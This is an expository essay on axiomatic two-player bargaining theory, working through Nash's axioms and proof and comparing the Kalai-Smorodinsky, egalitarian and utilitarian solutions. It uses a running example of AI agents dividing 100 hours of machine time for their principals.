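# Two-player bargaining solutions: what their axioms imply and how far they can guide AI agents dividing resources

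## The bargaining problem and the axioms

A bargaining problem arises when two parties can both gain by agreeing, but there is more than one possible agreement and they rank the possibilities differently. An employer and a trade union negotiating wages face this problem, as do two computer programs that need time on the same machine. A bargaining solution is a general rule that selects one of the outcomes open to the two parties, given what each gets if they fail to agree. Economists judge these rules by axioms, which are short conditions such as "waste nothing" or "treat identical parties identically". The same axioms could be used to govern how autonomous AI agents divide resources for their principals, the people or organisations they represent.

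The theory began with *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), in which John Nash asked how much the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each of two individuals. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, had answered that kind of question only for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Nash made the problem tractable with strong idealisations. He assumed that both bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, that each fully knows the other's preferences, and that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, which rules out threats.

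### Utility

The theory describes outcomes by their utility, a number that represents an agent's preferences. A ranking of outcomes fixes only the order of these numbers. Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Von Neumann and Morgenstern got more information about utilities from people's choices by including lotteries, options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities.

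The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If we give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff that makes the traveller indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4, because the lottery's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.

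The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we instead assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok gets 4, which is again three-quarters of the way up. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does αu + β for any positive α and any β. Schwarz compares this with temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and units. Calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C makes no sense, since the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F.

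This freedom is a problem for anyone dividing things between two agents, because their utilities alone don't show who cares more. Two travellers could answer every lottery question identically, and so have matching utilities, even though one finds Cardiff glorious and Amsterdam unbearable while the other finds all three cities mediocre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that comparing utilities between agents requires some further assumption.

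Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the lottery method works if and only if the agent's preferences meet a few conditions. For instance, the agent must be able to compare any two options, and must never prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. An agent with such circular preferences has no utility function of this kind, which bargaining theory requires. The theory assumes that agents meet these conditions, but whether a particular AI agent does depends on how it behaves.

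### The feasible set and the disagreement point

A bargaining problem is a pair (S, d). The feasible set S contains the pair of utilities that each possible agreement would give the two parties, plotted as points on a plane. The disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂) gives their utilities if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that any agreement in S needs the consent of both parties, while either one can bring about d alone by refusing.

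The standard model assumes that S includes its boundary, that neither party can get infinite utility, and that at least one point in S is better for both parties than d. It also assumes that S is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of S stays inside S, because the parties can use lotteries. Kıbrıs imagines a couple who disagree about going to the park or to the cinema. If they toss a coin, each partner's utility from the toss is the average of that partner's utilities from the two outings. Other odds give the other points on the line between the two outings.

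Because the players can agree to lotteries, the shape of S also depends on their attitudes to risk. In Kıbrıs's main example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff rate t between 0 and 1, and the Union's utility is 1 − t. If the candidate's utility is t, the outer edge of S is a straight line. If its utility is the square root of t, the candidate is risk-averse (it values a certain tariff of 1/4 as much as a coin toss between tariffs of 0 and 1). The edge then bulges outwards, even though the possible tariffs are the same.

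The Pareto frontier is the part of the edge of the feasible set S where neither party can gain unless the other loses. A bargaining solution f assigns to every problem (S, d) one point f(S, d) in S.

This definition describes a bargaining problem only by the utilities the agents can reach and the disagreement point. Suppose one of two agents must get a machine for all of its 100 available hours, and each agent values an hour at one unit of utility. The only physical agreements are (100, 0) and (0, 100), but lotteries over them add every point on the line between them, so the feasible set is the same as if the agents could split the hours. Every bargaining solution therefore gives the two problems the same pair of utilities. Economists call this property welfarism, and Kıbrıs notes that critics have long criticized the theory for it. The fact that one agent's principal paid for the machine,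 or needs the hours to run a hospital, affects the division only if it changes the utilities or the disagreement point.

### The machine-time example

Two agents, A and B, have 100 hours of computer time to divide. A's utility is u₁ and B's is u₂, and neither is below zero. The table below gives a basic version of the problem and three variants that each change one thing.

| Version | Assumption | Feasible set | Disagreement point |
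|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | An hour is worth 1 unit to either agent, and neither gets anything without a deal | u₁ + u₂ ≤ 100, a triangle with corners (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100) | (0, 0) |
| Capped | B can use at most 50 hours | u₁ + u₂ ≤ 100 and u₂ ≤ 50, a four-sided figure with corners (0, 0), (100, 0), (50, 50) and (0, 50) | (0, 0) |
| Double-value | An hour is worth 2 units to B | u₁ + u₂/2 ≤ 100, a triangle with corners (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 200) | (0, 0) |
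| Fallback | A gets 20 units without a deal | The same triangle as in the basic version | (20, 0) |

In the basic version, the whole sloping side of the triangle is the Pareto frontier. Nash got the same shape for bargainers who can pay each other in money, if their utility increases linearly with money over the sums at stake.

The cap removes the top of the triangle, so the frontier now runs only from (100, 0) to (50, 50). The flat top from (0, 50) to (50, 50) is part of the set's boundary, but only its right-hand end is on the frontier, because at every other point along it A could have more hours without B having fewer.

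In the fallback version, A has a standing offer of 20 hours on another machine, which lapses if A signs a deal with B. Agreements that give A less than 20 units are still feasible, but A has no reason to accept them. The other agreements form a smaller triangle with corners (20, 0), (100, 0) and (20, 80).

The double-value version looks the simplest but is the hardest to interpret, because it is not obvious what "2 units" means when the unit is arbitrary. Scale invariance, discussed below, is based on the unit being arbitrary.

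### The axioms

Pareto efficiency, individual rationality and symmetry apply to one problem at a time, so a single division can show that a rule breaks one of them. Scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives restrict how a rule's solutions to different problems relate to each other. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, calls the first kind of axiom "punctual" and the second "relational".

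Pareto efficiency requires that no other feasible outcome make one party better off without making the other worse off. Formally, if f(S, d) = u, then S contains no v with v₁ ≥ u₁ and v₂ ≥ u₂ and at least one of the two inequalities strict. In the basic version, (40, 40) fails because 20 hours go unused. Nash assumed a slightly weaker condition, which excludes a point only when both parties could do better at once. At (30, 50) in the capped version, only A could gain from the 20 unused hours because B already has all the time it can use, so the point satisfies Nash's condition but not Pareto efficiency.

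Individual rationality means that neither party gets less than at the disagreement point: f₁(S, d) ≥ d₁ and f₂(S, d) ≥ d₂. In the fallback version, it excludes any deal that leaves A with 10 units. Nash did not list it among his assumptions, but without it a rule could select a deal that one side would do better to reject.

Symmetry applies to problems that look the same from both sides. If (v₂, v₁) is in S whenever (v₁, v₂) is, and d₁ = d₂, then f₁(S, d) = f₂(S, d). Swapping A and B leaves the basic version unchanged, so the two must get equal utility there. The axiom still permits (10, 10), which leaves 80 hours unused. Osborne (2018) emphasises in the lecture notes *ECO2030* that symmetry directly restricts the solution only when the problem is symmetric. By itself, it therefore does not restrict the solution in the capped, double-value and fallback versions.

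Scale invariance requires that changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility, both of which are arbitrary, does not change the agreement chosen. Formally, for any positive numbers α₁ and α₂ and any β₁ and β₂, if we convert every point (u₁, u₂) of S, and d as well, to (α₁u₁ + β₁, α₂u₂ + β₂), the new solution must be the old solution converted in the same way. The double-value version is the basic version with B's utilities multiplied by 2, so a scale-invariant rule has to give B the same number of hours in both.

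Whether scale invariance is reasonable depends on where the utility scales come from. If B's scale came from questions about lotteries, the factor of 2 is arbitrary, and a rule has no reason to respond to it. But if both principals measure utility in money, and an hour earns B's principal twice as much, a scale-invariant rule ignores a real difference in earnings. Nash hardly needed an axiom for this, because in his 1950 paper the no-deal point is zero by convention and the graph is fixed only up to changes of scale.

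Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the most contested of the five axioms. It requires that the choice stay the same when unchosen options are removed and the chosen one remains available. Formally, if T is a smaller feasible set inside S, and f(S, d) lies in T, then f(T, d) = f(S, d). Suppose a rule picks (60, 40) in the basic version. The cap removes only points at which B has more than 50 units, so (60, 40) is still available, and a rule that satisfies IIA must pick it again.

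Nash defended the condition by imagining the two parties narrowing the field themselves. If they would settle on some point as a fair bargain given all the options, they should be willing to promise in advance not to pursue certain others, so long as the promise leaves that point open. The trouble is that the options removed may all be ones that favoured the same party. The cap takes away every outcome in which B does very well and leaves A's best outcome at 100, and one might think that B's claim is now weaker. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa raised an objection of this type in 1957, and according to Thomson Nash had voiced misgivings of his own four years earlier. Thomson prefers the name "contraction independence", which does not prejudge whether the lost options were irrelevant. (The conditions behind utility theory include another "independence" that sometimes carries the same full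 name. It concerns how a single agent ranks lotteries and has nothing to do with shrinking a feasible set.)

### Choosing a division without describing the haggling

These axioms concern how the chosen point relates to the feasible set, not offers, deadlines or who speaks first. Nash proved that only one rule meets his conditions, without modelling the negotiation itself. In another paper from the same year, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), he took a second approach, modelling the negotiation as a game in which each player acts alone. In the version published in 1953, which Kıbrıs quotes, Nash called the two approaches complementary and wrote that "each helps to justify and clarify the other". Research that connects them is called the Nash program, and Serrano has surveyed it several times.

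The axioms do not specify a bargaining procedure, so people have used them for quite different purposes, and what counts as evidence for an axiom depends on the purpose.

Nash offered the axioms mainly as predictions. His solution was meant to give the gains that two rational bargainers could expect. He justified efficiency by assuming that each bargainer wants as much as possible, and symmetry by assuming that the two are equally skilled. An axiom read as a prediction should be judged by how bargainers behave. Models of strategic play can show whether self-interested agents would behave as it predicts, and experiments can show whether people or language models do. Symmetry seems unreliable as a prediction about AI agents, because one principal may have a more capable model than the other.

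An axiom can also be a standard of fairness that an arbitrator would apply. Nash comes close to this reading when he writes of "fair bargains", and Kıbrıs treats it as a separate interpretation, under which a rule is a prescription to the parties. Laboratory evidence that people divide money differently does not refute such a standard. A stronger objection is a case where its requirements seem wrong on reflection, and the double-value version may be such a counterexample to scale invariance. Experiments still have some bearing, because they show which divisions people will accept.

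Engineers also use axioms as design requirements. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) considered machines that different designers program to pursue different goals, and asked what rules of interaction the designers would want. Their list includes efficiency, stability (no designer gains by building a manipulative agent), little computation, no central decision maker, and symmetry. They expected some of these to conflict. They put Pareto efficiency ahead of maximizing total utility, arguing that no self-interested agent would accept less to raise the sum. Their symmetry condition requires that no agent have a special role in the procedure. This differs from Nash's condition, and a procedure with identical roles can still produce an unequal division. Scale invariance is also useful to designers because it prevents the division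 of machine time from changing when a programmer multiplies a reward function by ten.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein also thought that game theory suits computers better than people, because a program fixes its strategy before play begins. That describes the hand-written agents of the 1990s well, but language-model agents less so, because their designers cannot find a bargaining strategy by reading the code. The practical test of an axiom as a design requirement is therefore whether anyone can build a procedure whose results satisfy it, even after principals start looking for ways to game the procedure.

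## What Nash's axioms prove

Nash proved that exactly one bargaining solution, the Nash solution, satisfies Pareto efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and IIA. It picks the feasible point with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. That is, it maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) over the points of S that give neither party less than its disagreement payoff.

Maximising the product favours balanced splits. In the basic version of the machine-time example, a 60–40 split has a product of 2,400 and a 50–50 split has a product of 2,500, although both sum to 100. If all of B's utilities double, every product doubles too, so the same point still has the largest product.

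Every bargaining problem has exactly one such point. A largest product exists because S is bounded and includes its boundary. Two different points can't tie for it, because S is convex and so contains their midpoint, which has a larger product. For example, (20, 80) and (80, 20) both have a product of 1,600, but their midpoint, (50, 50), has a product of 2,500.

The Nash solution also satisfies individual rationality. Since S contains at least one point that is better than d for both parties, the largest product of gains is positive, so both parties gain.

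### The proof

The Nash solution satisfies the axioms. It is efficient because if one party could gain without the other losing, the product of their gains would rise. In a symmetric problem, the mirror image of the chosen point has the same product, and only one point has the highest product, so the chosen point must be its own mirror image. Changing the zero of a utility scale doesn't affect gains, and changing the unit multiplies every product by the same number, so neither changes which point is chosen. The solution satisfies IIA because the point with the highest product still has the highest product after other points are removed.

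The harder part is to show that no other rule satisfies the four axioms. For any rule f that satisfies them and any problem (S, d), Nash argued as follows.

1. Subtract d₁ from all of A's utilities and d₂ from all of B's. The disagreement point is now (0, 0), and by scale invariance the rule's choice shifts by the same amounts.
2. Divide each party's utilities by what that party gets at the product-maximising point. This point becomes (1, 1). Its product is 1, which is still the largest in the set.
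3. Now no point of S can have u₁ + u₂ greater than 2. Suppose some point v did. By convexity, S contains the whole line from (1, 1) to v. A fraction t of the way along it, the product is 1 + t(v₁ + v₂ − 2) + t²(v₁ − 1)(v₂ − 1). The second term is positive, and for small enough t it outweighs the third, so the product exceeds 1. But 1 was the largest product.
4. Draw a big symmetric set T around S, with one edge along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. (Nash used a square. Since S is bounded, a large enough square always contains it.) T looks the same from both sides, so symmetry puts f(T) on the diagonal u₁ = u₂. Efficiency then puts it at the end of the diagonal, (1, 1).
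5. S lies inside T and contains (1, 1), so IIA requires f(S) to be (1, 1) as well. Undo the rescaling, and f has chosen the product-maximising point of the original problem.

The proof solves a hypothetical symmetric problem whose feasible set, T, includes points that aren't available to the bargainers. It then uses IIA to apply the same solution to the actual problem, which may not be symmetric. Objections to the theorem therefore tend to focus on this last step.

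### The machine-time example

In the basic version, the disagreement point is already (0, 0), and the product of the agents' utilities is largest at (50, 50). Dividing both agents' utilities by 50 turns the feasible set into a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). This triangle is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency directly give (1, 1), which means 50 hours each.

In the double-value version, if A gets u₁ units, B can get 2(100 − u₁). The product, 2u₁(100 − u₁), is largest at u₁ = 50, where B has 100 units. Dividing A's utilities by 50 and B's by 100 removes the doubling and gives the same triangle as before. The solution (1, 1) now stands for 50 units to A and 100 to B, which is again 50 hours each.

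The capped version requires IIA because its set is not symmetric: after division by 50, the corners are (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). This set lies inside the basic triangle, where the answer is (1, 1). Since the capped set also contains (1, 1), IIA makes that its answer too. B therefore gets 50 hours, which is all it can use and the same as it would get without the cap.

In the fallback version, subtracting A's 20 units leaves a triangle of possible gains with corners (0, 0), (80, 0) and (0, 80). Each agent gains 40, so A ends up with 60 hours and B with 40.

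The solutions to these cases are easy to guess. Nash gave a more complicated case, in which Bill and Jack can swap goods but have no money. At the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Bill gives up the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. If he kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a larger sum but a product of only 56. In effect, one unit of Jack's utility counts as much as 12/5, or 2.4, units of Bill's at the solution. This exchange rate comes from the rescaling in the second step of the proof and would change if Jack's utilities used a different unit, so it does not measure who cares more about anything.

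When the parties can pay each other and their utility is linear in money, the Nash solution gives them equal money profits.

### Dropping symmetry

Without symmetry, a rule no longer has to choose the midpoint of T's straight edge. It could choose the point on that edge where A gets 70% of A's maximum gain, and scale invariance and IIA would then extend that choice to every other problem, as they extend the midpoint in Nash's proof. The result is a weighted Nash solution, which maximises (u₁ − d₁)^α (u₂ − d₂)^(1−α) for some weight α between 0 and 1. A weight of one half gives the ordinary Nash solution. In the basic version A gets 100α hours, so a weight of 0.7 gives A 70 hours.

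Harsanyi and Selten introduced solutions of this kind for parties who don't know everything about each other (*A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, 1972). Kalai derived the family more simply from Nash's remaining axioms (*Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, 1977). However, those axioms no longer guarantee individual rationality. A rule that always gives B as much as possible, whatever happens to A, is efficient and satisfies scale invariance and IIA. In the fallback version, it would give B all 100 hours and leave A with less than its standing offer.

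Kalai also showed that unequal weights can arise from the symmetric solution when one or both parties stand for several identical players. Suppose A represents two principals who benefit equally from every hour it gets, while B represents one. The symmetric solution for three players maximises u₁ × u₁ × u₂, which gives A two-thirds of the time. This is a practical worry for AI agents, because a principal who could register one agent as two would get about 67 hours instead of 50.

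The three remaining axioms don't determine the weight. Anbarci and Sun (2012) criticize both earlier results for this in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, and propose an axiom that does determine it. The axiom requires the solution to give each party at least its expected utility from a lottery in which A dictates the outcome with probability α and B dictates it otherwise. Neither may push the other below the disagreement point. In the capped version with α = 1/2, the lottery is worth 50 units to A and 25 to B, so the Nash solution of (50, 50) satisfies the axiom. The Nash solution with weight α is the only one that satisfies both this axiom and IIA, so efficiency and scale invariance don't have to be assumed separately. Hervé Moulin proved the equal-weight case in 1983.

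Designers can use the weight to account for facts that the utilities leave out. If A's principal paid for 70% of the machine, designers could give A a weight of 0.7, but they would have to justify that choice on grounds outside the theory.

### Dropping efficiency

Without the efficiency axiom, a rule that always selects the disagreement point satisfies Nash's remaining axioms. It treats identical parties identically, its outcome rescales correctly when the parties' utility scales change, and removing other options never affects it. The rule is useless, though, because the parties never make a deal.

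*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) showed that the theorem doesn't have to assume efficiency, which is a strong assumption about two self-interested parties. It is enough to require that both parties get strictly more than at the disagreement point. Efficiency then follows from scale invariance and IIA.

In the basic version, suppose a rule picks (40, 40), wasting 20 hours. Multiplying both agents' utilities by 0.8 shrinks the feasible set to the triangle u₁ + u₂ ≤ 80. This triangle lies inside the original and still contains (40, 40), so IIA requires the rule to pick (40, 40) again. But the smaller triangle is also a rescaled copy of the original, so scale invariance requires the rule to pick (32, 32), which contradicts IIA. The same contradiction arises for any wasteful choice in which both agents gain something.

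Weakening the axiom to ordinary individual rationality, which permits a party to gain nothing, allows only one other rule, which always selects disagreement. Roth regards individual rationality as the more elementary requirement because it concerns what each party would accept rather than what the two achieve together. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, notes that the substitution also works for the weighted solutions.

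Suppose two agents always reach deals that benefit both, and those deals depend only on the feasible set and the disagreement point. If the agents regularly leave machine time unused, Roth's result implies that their deals must violate scale invariance or IIA.

### Dropping scale invariance or IIA

Dropping scale invariance allows rules that compare the two parties' utilities directly, such as the egalitarian solution (if efficiency takes Nash's weaker form) and the utilitarian rule (with a suitable way to break ties). Dropping IIA allows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which depends on the best outcome each party could get.

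### What the theorem takes for granted

Nash assumed that each party knows the other's preferences. If parties report their own preferences instead, scale invariance means that they gain nothing by rescaling their utilities, but they can still gain by misreporting the shape of their utility functions. In Kıbrıs's tariff negotiation, the Nash solution sets the tariff at 1/2 if both sides are risk-neutral. If the candidate country is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to 1/3, which is worse for the candidate. Kıbrıs cites a general result that a party's Nash payoff rises as its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Similarly, an agent that valued machine time by the square root of the hours would get about 33 hours if it reported this honestly, and 50 if it claimed that every hour was worth the same.

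When parties have private information, a solution must specify an outcome for each thing they might know. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, generalised the Nash solution to this case with three axioms, one of them an extended form of IIA. These axioms identify a set of solutions, so they don't guarantee a single answer as Nash's do.

The disagreement point must also be fixed before bargaining starts. In the machine-time example, each extra unit A can get without a deal raises A's share by half an hour, so A has a reason to exaggerate its alternatives or improve them. In the 1953 paper, Nash extended the theory to cases where the parties can make threats.

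The third step of the proof relies on convexity, which depends on lotteries. Suppose the machine must go to one agent for all 100 hours and the agents refuse to toss a coin. The only efficient outcomes are then (100, 0) and (0, 100). Neither is symmetric, so no rule can satisfy both the efficiency and symmetry axioms. A coin toss solves this in theory, but the loser would then want to renegotiate, and the theorem applies only if something holds both agents to the result.

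This is part of a broader assumption that the parties can make binding agreements. Treutlein considers an extreme case without such agreements: agents in parts of the universe that can't affect each other. Each agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Treutlein suggests that they might settle on the Nash solution as a Schelling point, an answer each expects the others to find independently, because it follows from simple axioms. Treutlein describes this argument as informal.

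Even agents that all settle on the same point could fail to reach it. In one of Treutlein's examples, each of two agents chooses a pair of utilities that add up to 1, one for each agent, and the Nash solution gives each agent a total of 1. Both could choose (0.5, 0.5), or one could choose (2, −1) while the other chooses (−1, 2). But if one chooses (2, −1) and the other chooses (0.5, 0.5), the totals are 2.5 and −0.5, and the agent with −0.5 is worse off than without cooperation. Treutlein expects such cases to be rare, but they show that agreeing on the total utilities doesn't determine what each agent should do.

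### An agreed description of the problem

The theorem also requires the two parties to describe their problem in the same way and to accept welfarism, under which the solution depends only on utilities. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, point out that a welfarist theory that ignores the arbitrary features of utility scales also ignores some real features of the things at stake.

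de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, constructs five quite different problems that share one feasible set. In one, two people who are neutral towards risk bargain over up to four dollars each, and an agreement on two dollars each seems natural. In another, the first person can get up to sixteen dollars, but the utility scale counts four of that person's dollars as one unit. The same point in the feasible set now means an expected eight dollars for one person and two for the other. A third problem is about dividing four apples and four bananas between people with different tastes. All five are symmetric in Nash's sense, but de Clippel argues that only the first is clearly symmetric in its economic description. The usual defence of the symmetry axiom, that equally skilled bargainers in the same position should do equally well, therefore doesn't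 obviously cover the others.

De Clippel's remedy is to restate the axioms in terms of goods and preferences. Many more rules satisfy the restated axioms, but Nash's solution is again the only one if we also require that the solution not depend on how the parties rank outcomes they can't have. This condition is easier to evaluate than a blanket assumption that only utilities matter.

Even parties who agree on the utilities may disagree about where to measure them from. Nalebuff (2021), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, recalls representing a company in a negotiation with a partner 2,000 times its size. The partner could buy ingredients more cheaply, which would save $5 million, and they had to decide how to split the saving. The larger firm asked for $4 million, arguing that money mattered less to it, so it needed that much to gain as much as Nalebuff's side would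 from $1 million. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the larger firm, it could easily give up $4 million. Each side would then be making a similar sacrifice compared with getting the whole saving.

Nash's axioms support neither argument. When the frontier is straight, scale invariance removes the difference in how much each side values a dollar, and the solution is $2.5 million each, whether one counts gains or sacrifices.

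The two ways of counting give different divisions when the frontier isn't a straight line across the whole set. In Nalebuff's example, Bea wants a whole serving of broccoli and Abe wants only two-thirds of it. Nash's axioms give them half each if we measure gains from no deal, but one-third to Abe and two-thirds to Bea if we measure sacrifices from the best outcome each could hope for.

The same argument applies to the capped version of the machine-time example. A can get at most 100 hours and B at most 50. If each player's sacrifice is the shortfall from that maximum, the two sacrifices add up to 50 hours everywhere on the frontier. Adding options that are bad for B makes the set of possible sacrifices symmetric. Symmetry and efficiency then require each player to sacrifice 25 hours, and IIA implies that the same division solves the original problem. A gets 75 hours and B gets 25, whereas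 the ordinary Nash solution gave them 50 each.

The argument's weak point is that the options it adds would leave B worse off than no deal, so B would never accept them. But Nalebuff finds a similar weakness in the ordinary calculation, where the proof adds outcomes that give B more than 50 hours and so counts B as giving up time it couldn't have used. Nalebuff therefore proposes applying IIA only when neither set contains an outcome worse than disagreement for either party, and each party's best outcome is the same in both sets.

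With this restriction and a mild continuity condition, the axioms allow a range of points instead of a single one. The range runs from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to the point with the largest sum of utilities when each party's best outcome counts as 1. In the capped version, A can get anything from 50 to about 67 hours, which just includes the ordinary answer but rules out the 75–25 split.

A reply, *On perspective invariance in bargaining*, changes the IIA condition differently and obtains an extension of the Nash solution that gives the same result from both starting points. The conflict can be avoided, then, but only by making a further choice about the axioms. Two AI agents that both followed Nash's axioms could still demand incompatible divisions if one counted gains and the other counted sacrifices, and each principal would prefer whichever count favoured its own agent. A protocol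 would therefore have to specify the starting point as well as the rule.

### From the theorem to how agents should or will behave

The proof is valid, so anyone who accepts the four axioms for a class of problems must also accept the Nash solution for that class. Someone who thinks it unfair that the risk-averse candidate country gets a worse tariff must therefore reject at least one axiom or deny that utilities contain all the relevant facts. The proof can't settle whether to give up the fairness judgment, an axiom, or the assumption about utilities.

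Using the theorem to predict bargains requires evidence that agents satisfy the axioms, and a single bargain provides very little. If A and B split the 100 hours equally in the basic case, the result fits the Nash solution and every other efficient, symmetric rule. Testing scale invariance requires changing a payoff scale, and testing IIA requires removing an option, then observing what the same agents do.

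A designer can have software collect both agents' utilities and compute the Nash solution directly, instead of predicting what the agents would agree to. The theorem guarantees that the result satisfies the axioms, but only for the utilities and disagreement point the agents reported.

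## What other solutions keep and give up

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the egalitarian solution and the utilitarian rule each give up at least one of Nash's axioms. The utilitarian rule may leave one party with nothing.

### Three rules

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses the best outcome each party could hope for. Let a₁ be the most that A could get from any agreement that leaves B no worse off than at the disagreement point, and define a₂ in the same way for B. Economists call (a₁, a₂) the ideal point, and it is usually out of reach. The solution is the efficient point at which

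(u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂).

On a graph, this solution is the highest feasible point on the line from d to the ideal point. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that only this solution satisfies their four axioms. Some cluster schedulers, the programs that share out a data centre's processors and memory, equalise fractions in a similar way.

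The egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain, the largest g for which (d₁ + g, d₂ + g) is feasible. It belongs to a family of rules that fix the ratio of the two gains. Kalai introduced this family in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977).

The utilitarian rule maximises u₁ + u₂. This can leave a party below its disagreement payoff, so Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, applies the rule only to individually rational points.

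The table gives the hours for A and B, in that order, in each version of the machine-time example.

| Version | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | Any full split |
| Capped | 50 / 50 | 66.7 / 33.3 | 50 / 50 | Any full split with at most 50 for B |
| Double-value | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 66.7 / 33.3 | 0 / 100 |
| Fallback | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | Any full split |

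In the capped version, the ideal point is (100, 50), so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A twice as much as B. In the double-value version, the egalitarian solution gives each agent 66.7 units, which B gets from 33.3 hours. The utilitarian rule gives B the whole machine in that version, because every hour moved from A to B adds one unit to the total. It would do the same if an hour were worth 1.01 units to B. In the other three versions, every division that uses all the hours has the same total, so the rule needs a tie-breaker.

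### Individual monotonicity or IIA

Under the Nash solution, a party can lose when its options improve. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, illustrate this with two feasible sets, one inside the other, that share a disagreement point. The Nash solution is (0.7, 0.7) in the smaller set and (0.8, 0.65) in the larger one. The smaller set can be the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and the larger set can add the outcome (0.8, 0.65) and its lotteries with the others. For any given payoff to the first party, the larger set lets the second party get at least as much as before, but the second party's payoff under the Nash solution falls from 0.7 to 0.65.

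This happens because the Nash solution responds to percentage changes. Moving to the new outcome raises the first party's gain by 14% and lowers the second's by 7%, so the product of their gains rises. If the new outcome came from a software upgrade, the second party's principal would have a reason to block it.

Individual monotonicity rules this out. Suppose A's highest possible utility is the same in S and T, and for each utility A might get, the most B can get is at least as large in T as in S. Then the solution must give B at least as much in T as in S, and the same must hold with A and B exchanged. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. It selects (0.7, 0.7) in both sets above.

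The proof for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution finds a smaller symmetric set inside the actual feasible set, whereas Nash's proof placed the feasible set inside a larger symmetric one. The proof for the capped version goes as follows.

1. Divide A's utilities by 100 and B's by 50, so that each agent's best outcome counts as 1. The corners are now (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0, 1), and the highest point with equal fractions is (2/3, 2/3).
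2. Consider the smaller figure with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2/3, 2/3) and (0, 1). It is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency give (2/3, 2/3).
3. Return to the full figure. This adds options and leaves both best outcomes at 1, so individual monotonicity guarantees each agent at least 2/3. Only (2/3, 2/3) does that.
4. Undo the rescaling. A gets 66.7 hours and B gets 33.3.

No efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule can satisfy both IIA and individual monotonicity, because each of these two axioms leads to a different solution.

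The cap takes away only hours that B wasn't going to get under either solution. Choosing between the solutions means deciding whether B should get less because of it.

A defender of IIA would say that B shouldn't lose 17 of its 50 hours. B can use all 50 as well as before, and the only reason to take any away is that B couldn't have used extra hours it was never going to receive. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also gives B a reason to lie. If B admits that it can use only 50 hours, it gets 33.3, but if it claims that it can use all 100, it gets 50. Under the Nash solution, B gets 50 hours either way.

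On the other hand, an equal split gives B its best possible outcome and A only half of its own, so A makes all the concessions. The equal split also looks fair partly because we assume that an hour is worth the same to both agents, and a scale-invariant rule cannot use that assumption. If the units are arbitrary, we need another way to judge how well each agent has done. Peitler (2023) argues in *Rational Bargaining* that we can compare each agent's utility with its best possible outcome. The cap halves B's best outcome, so by this measure the same 50 hours now count as full success for B instead of half.

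I would therefore judge the case by what the designer knows.

The equal split is easier to defend if engineers can verify that an hour accomplishes as much for one principal as for the other. If they know only how each agent ranks lotteries, the argument based on each agent's best outcome is stronger. Laboratory tests of IIA can add evidence about which division people reach.

Kıbrıs (2004), in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, describes a weaker form of IIA, due to Roth, that applies only when removing options leaves each party's best outcome unchanged. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both satisfy it, so they disagree about IIA only when a party's best outcome changes. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, proposes a compromise that guarantees each party at least the smaller of its payoffs under the two solutions.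 In the capped version, this allows A anything from 50 to 66.7 hours. Adding IIA to the guarantee gives the Nash solution, and adding individual monotonicity gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

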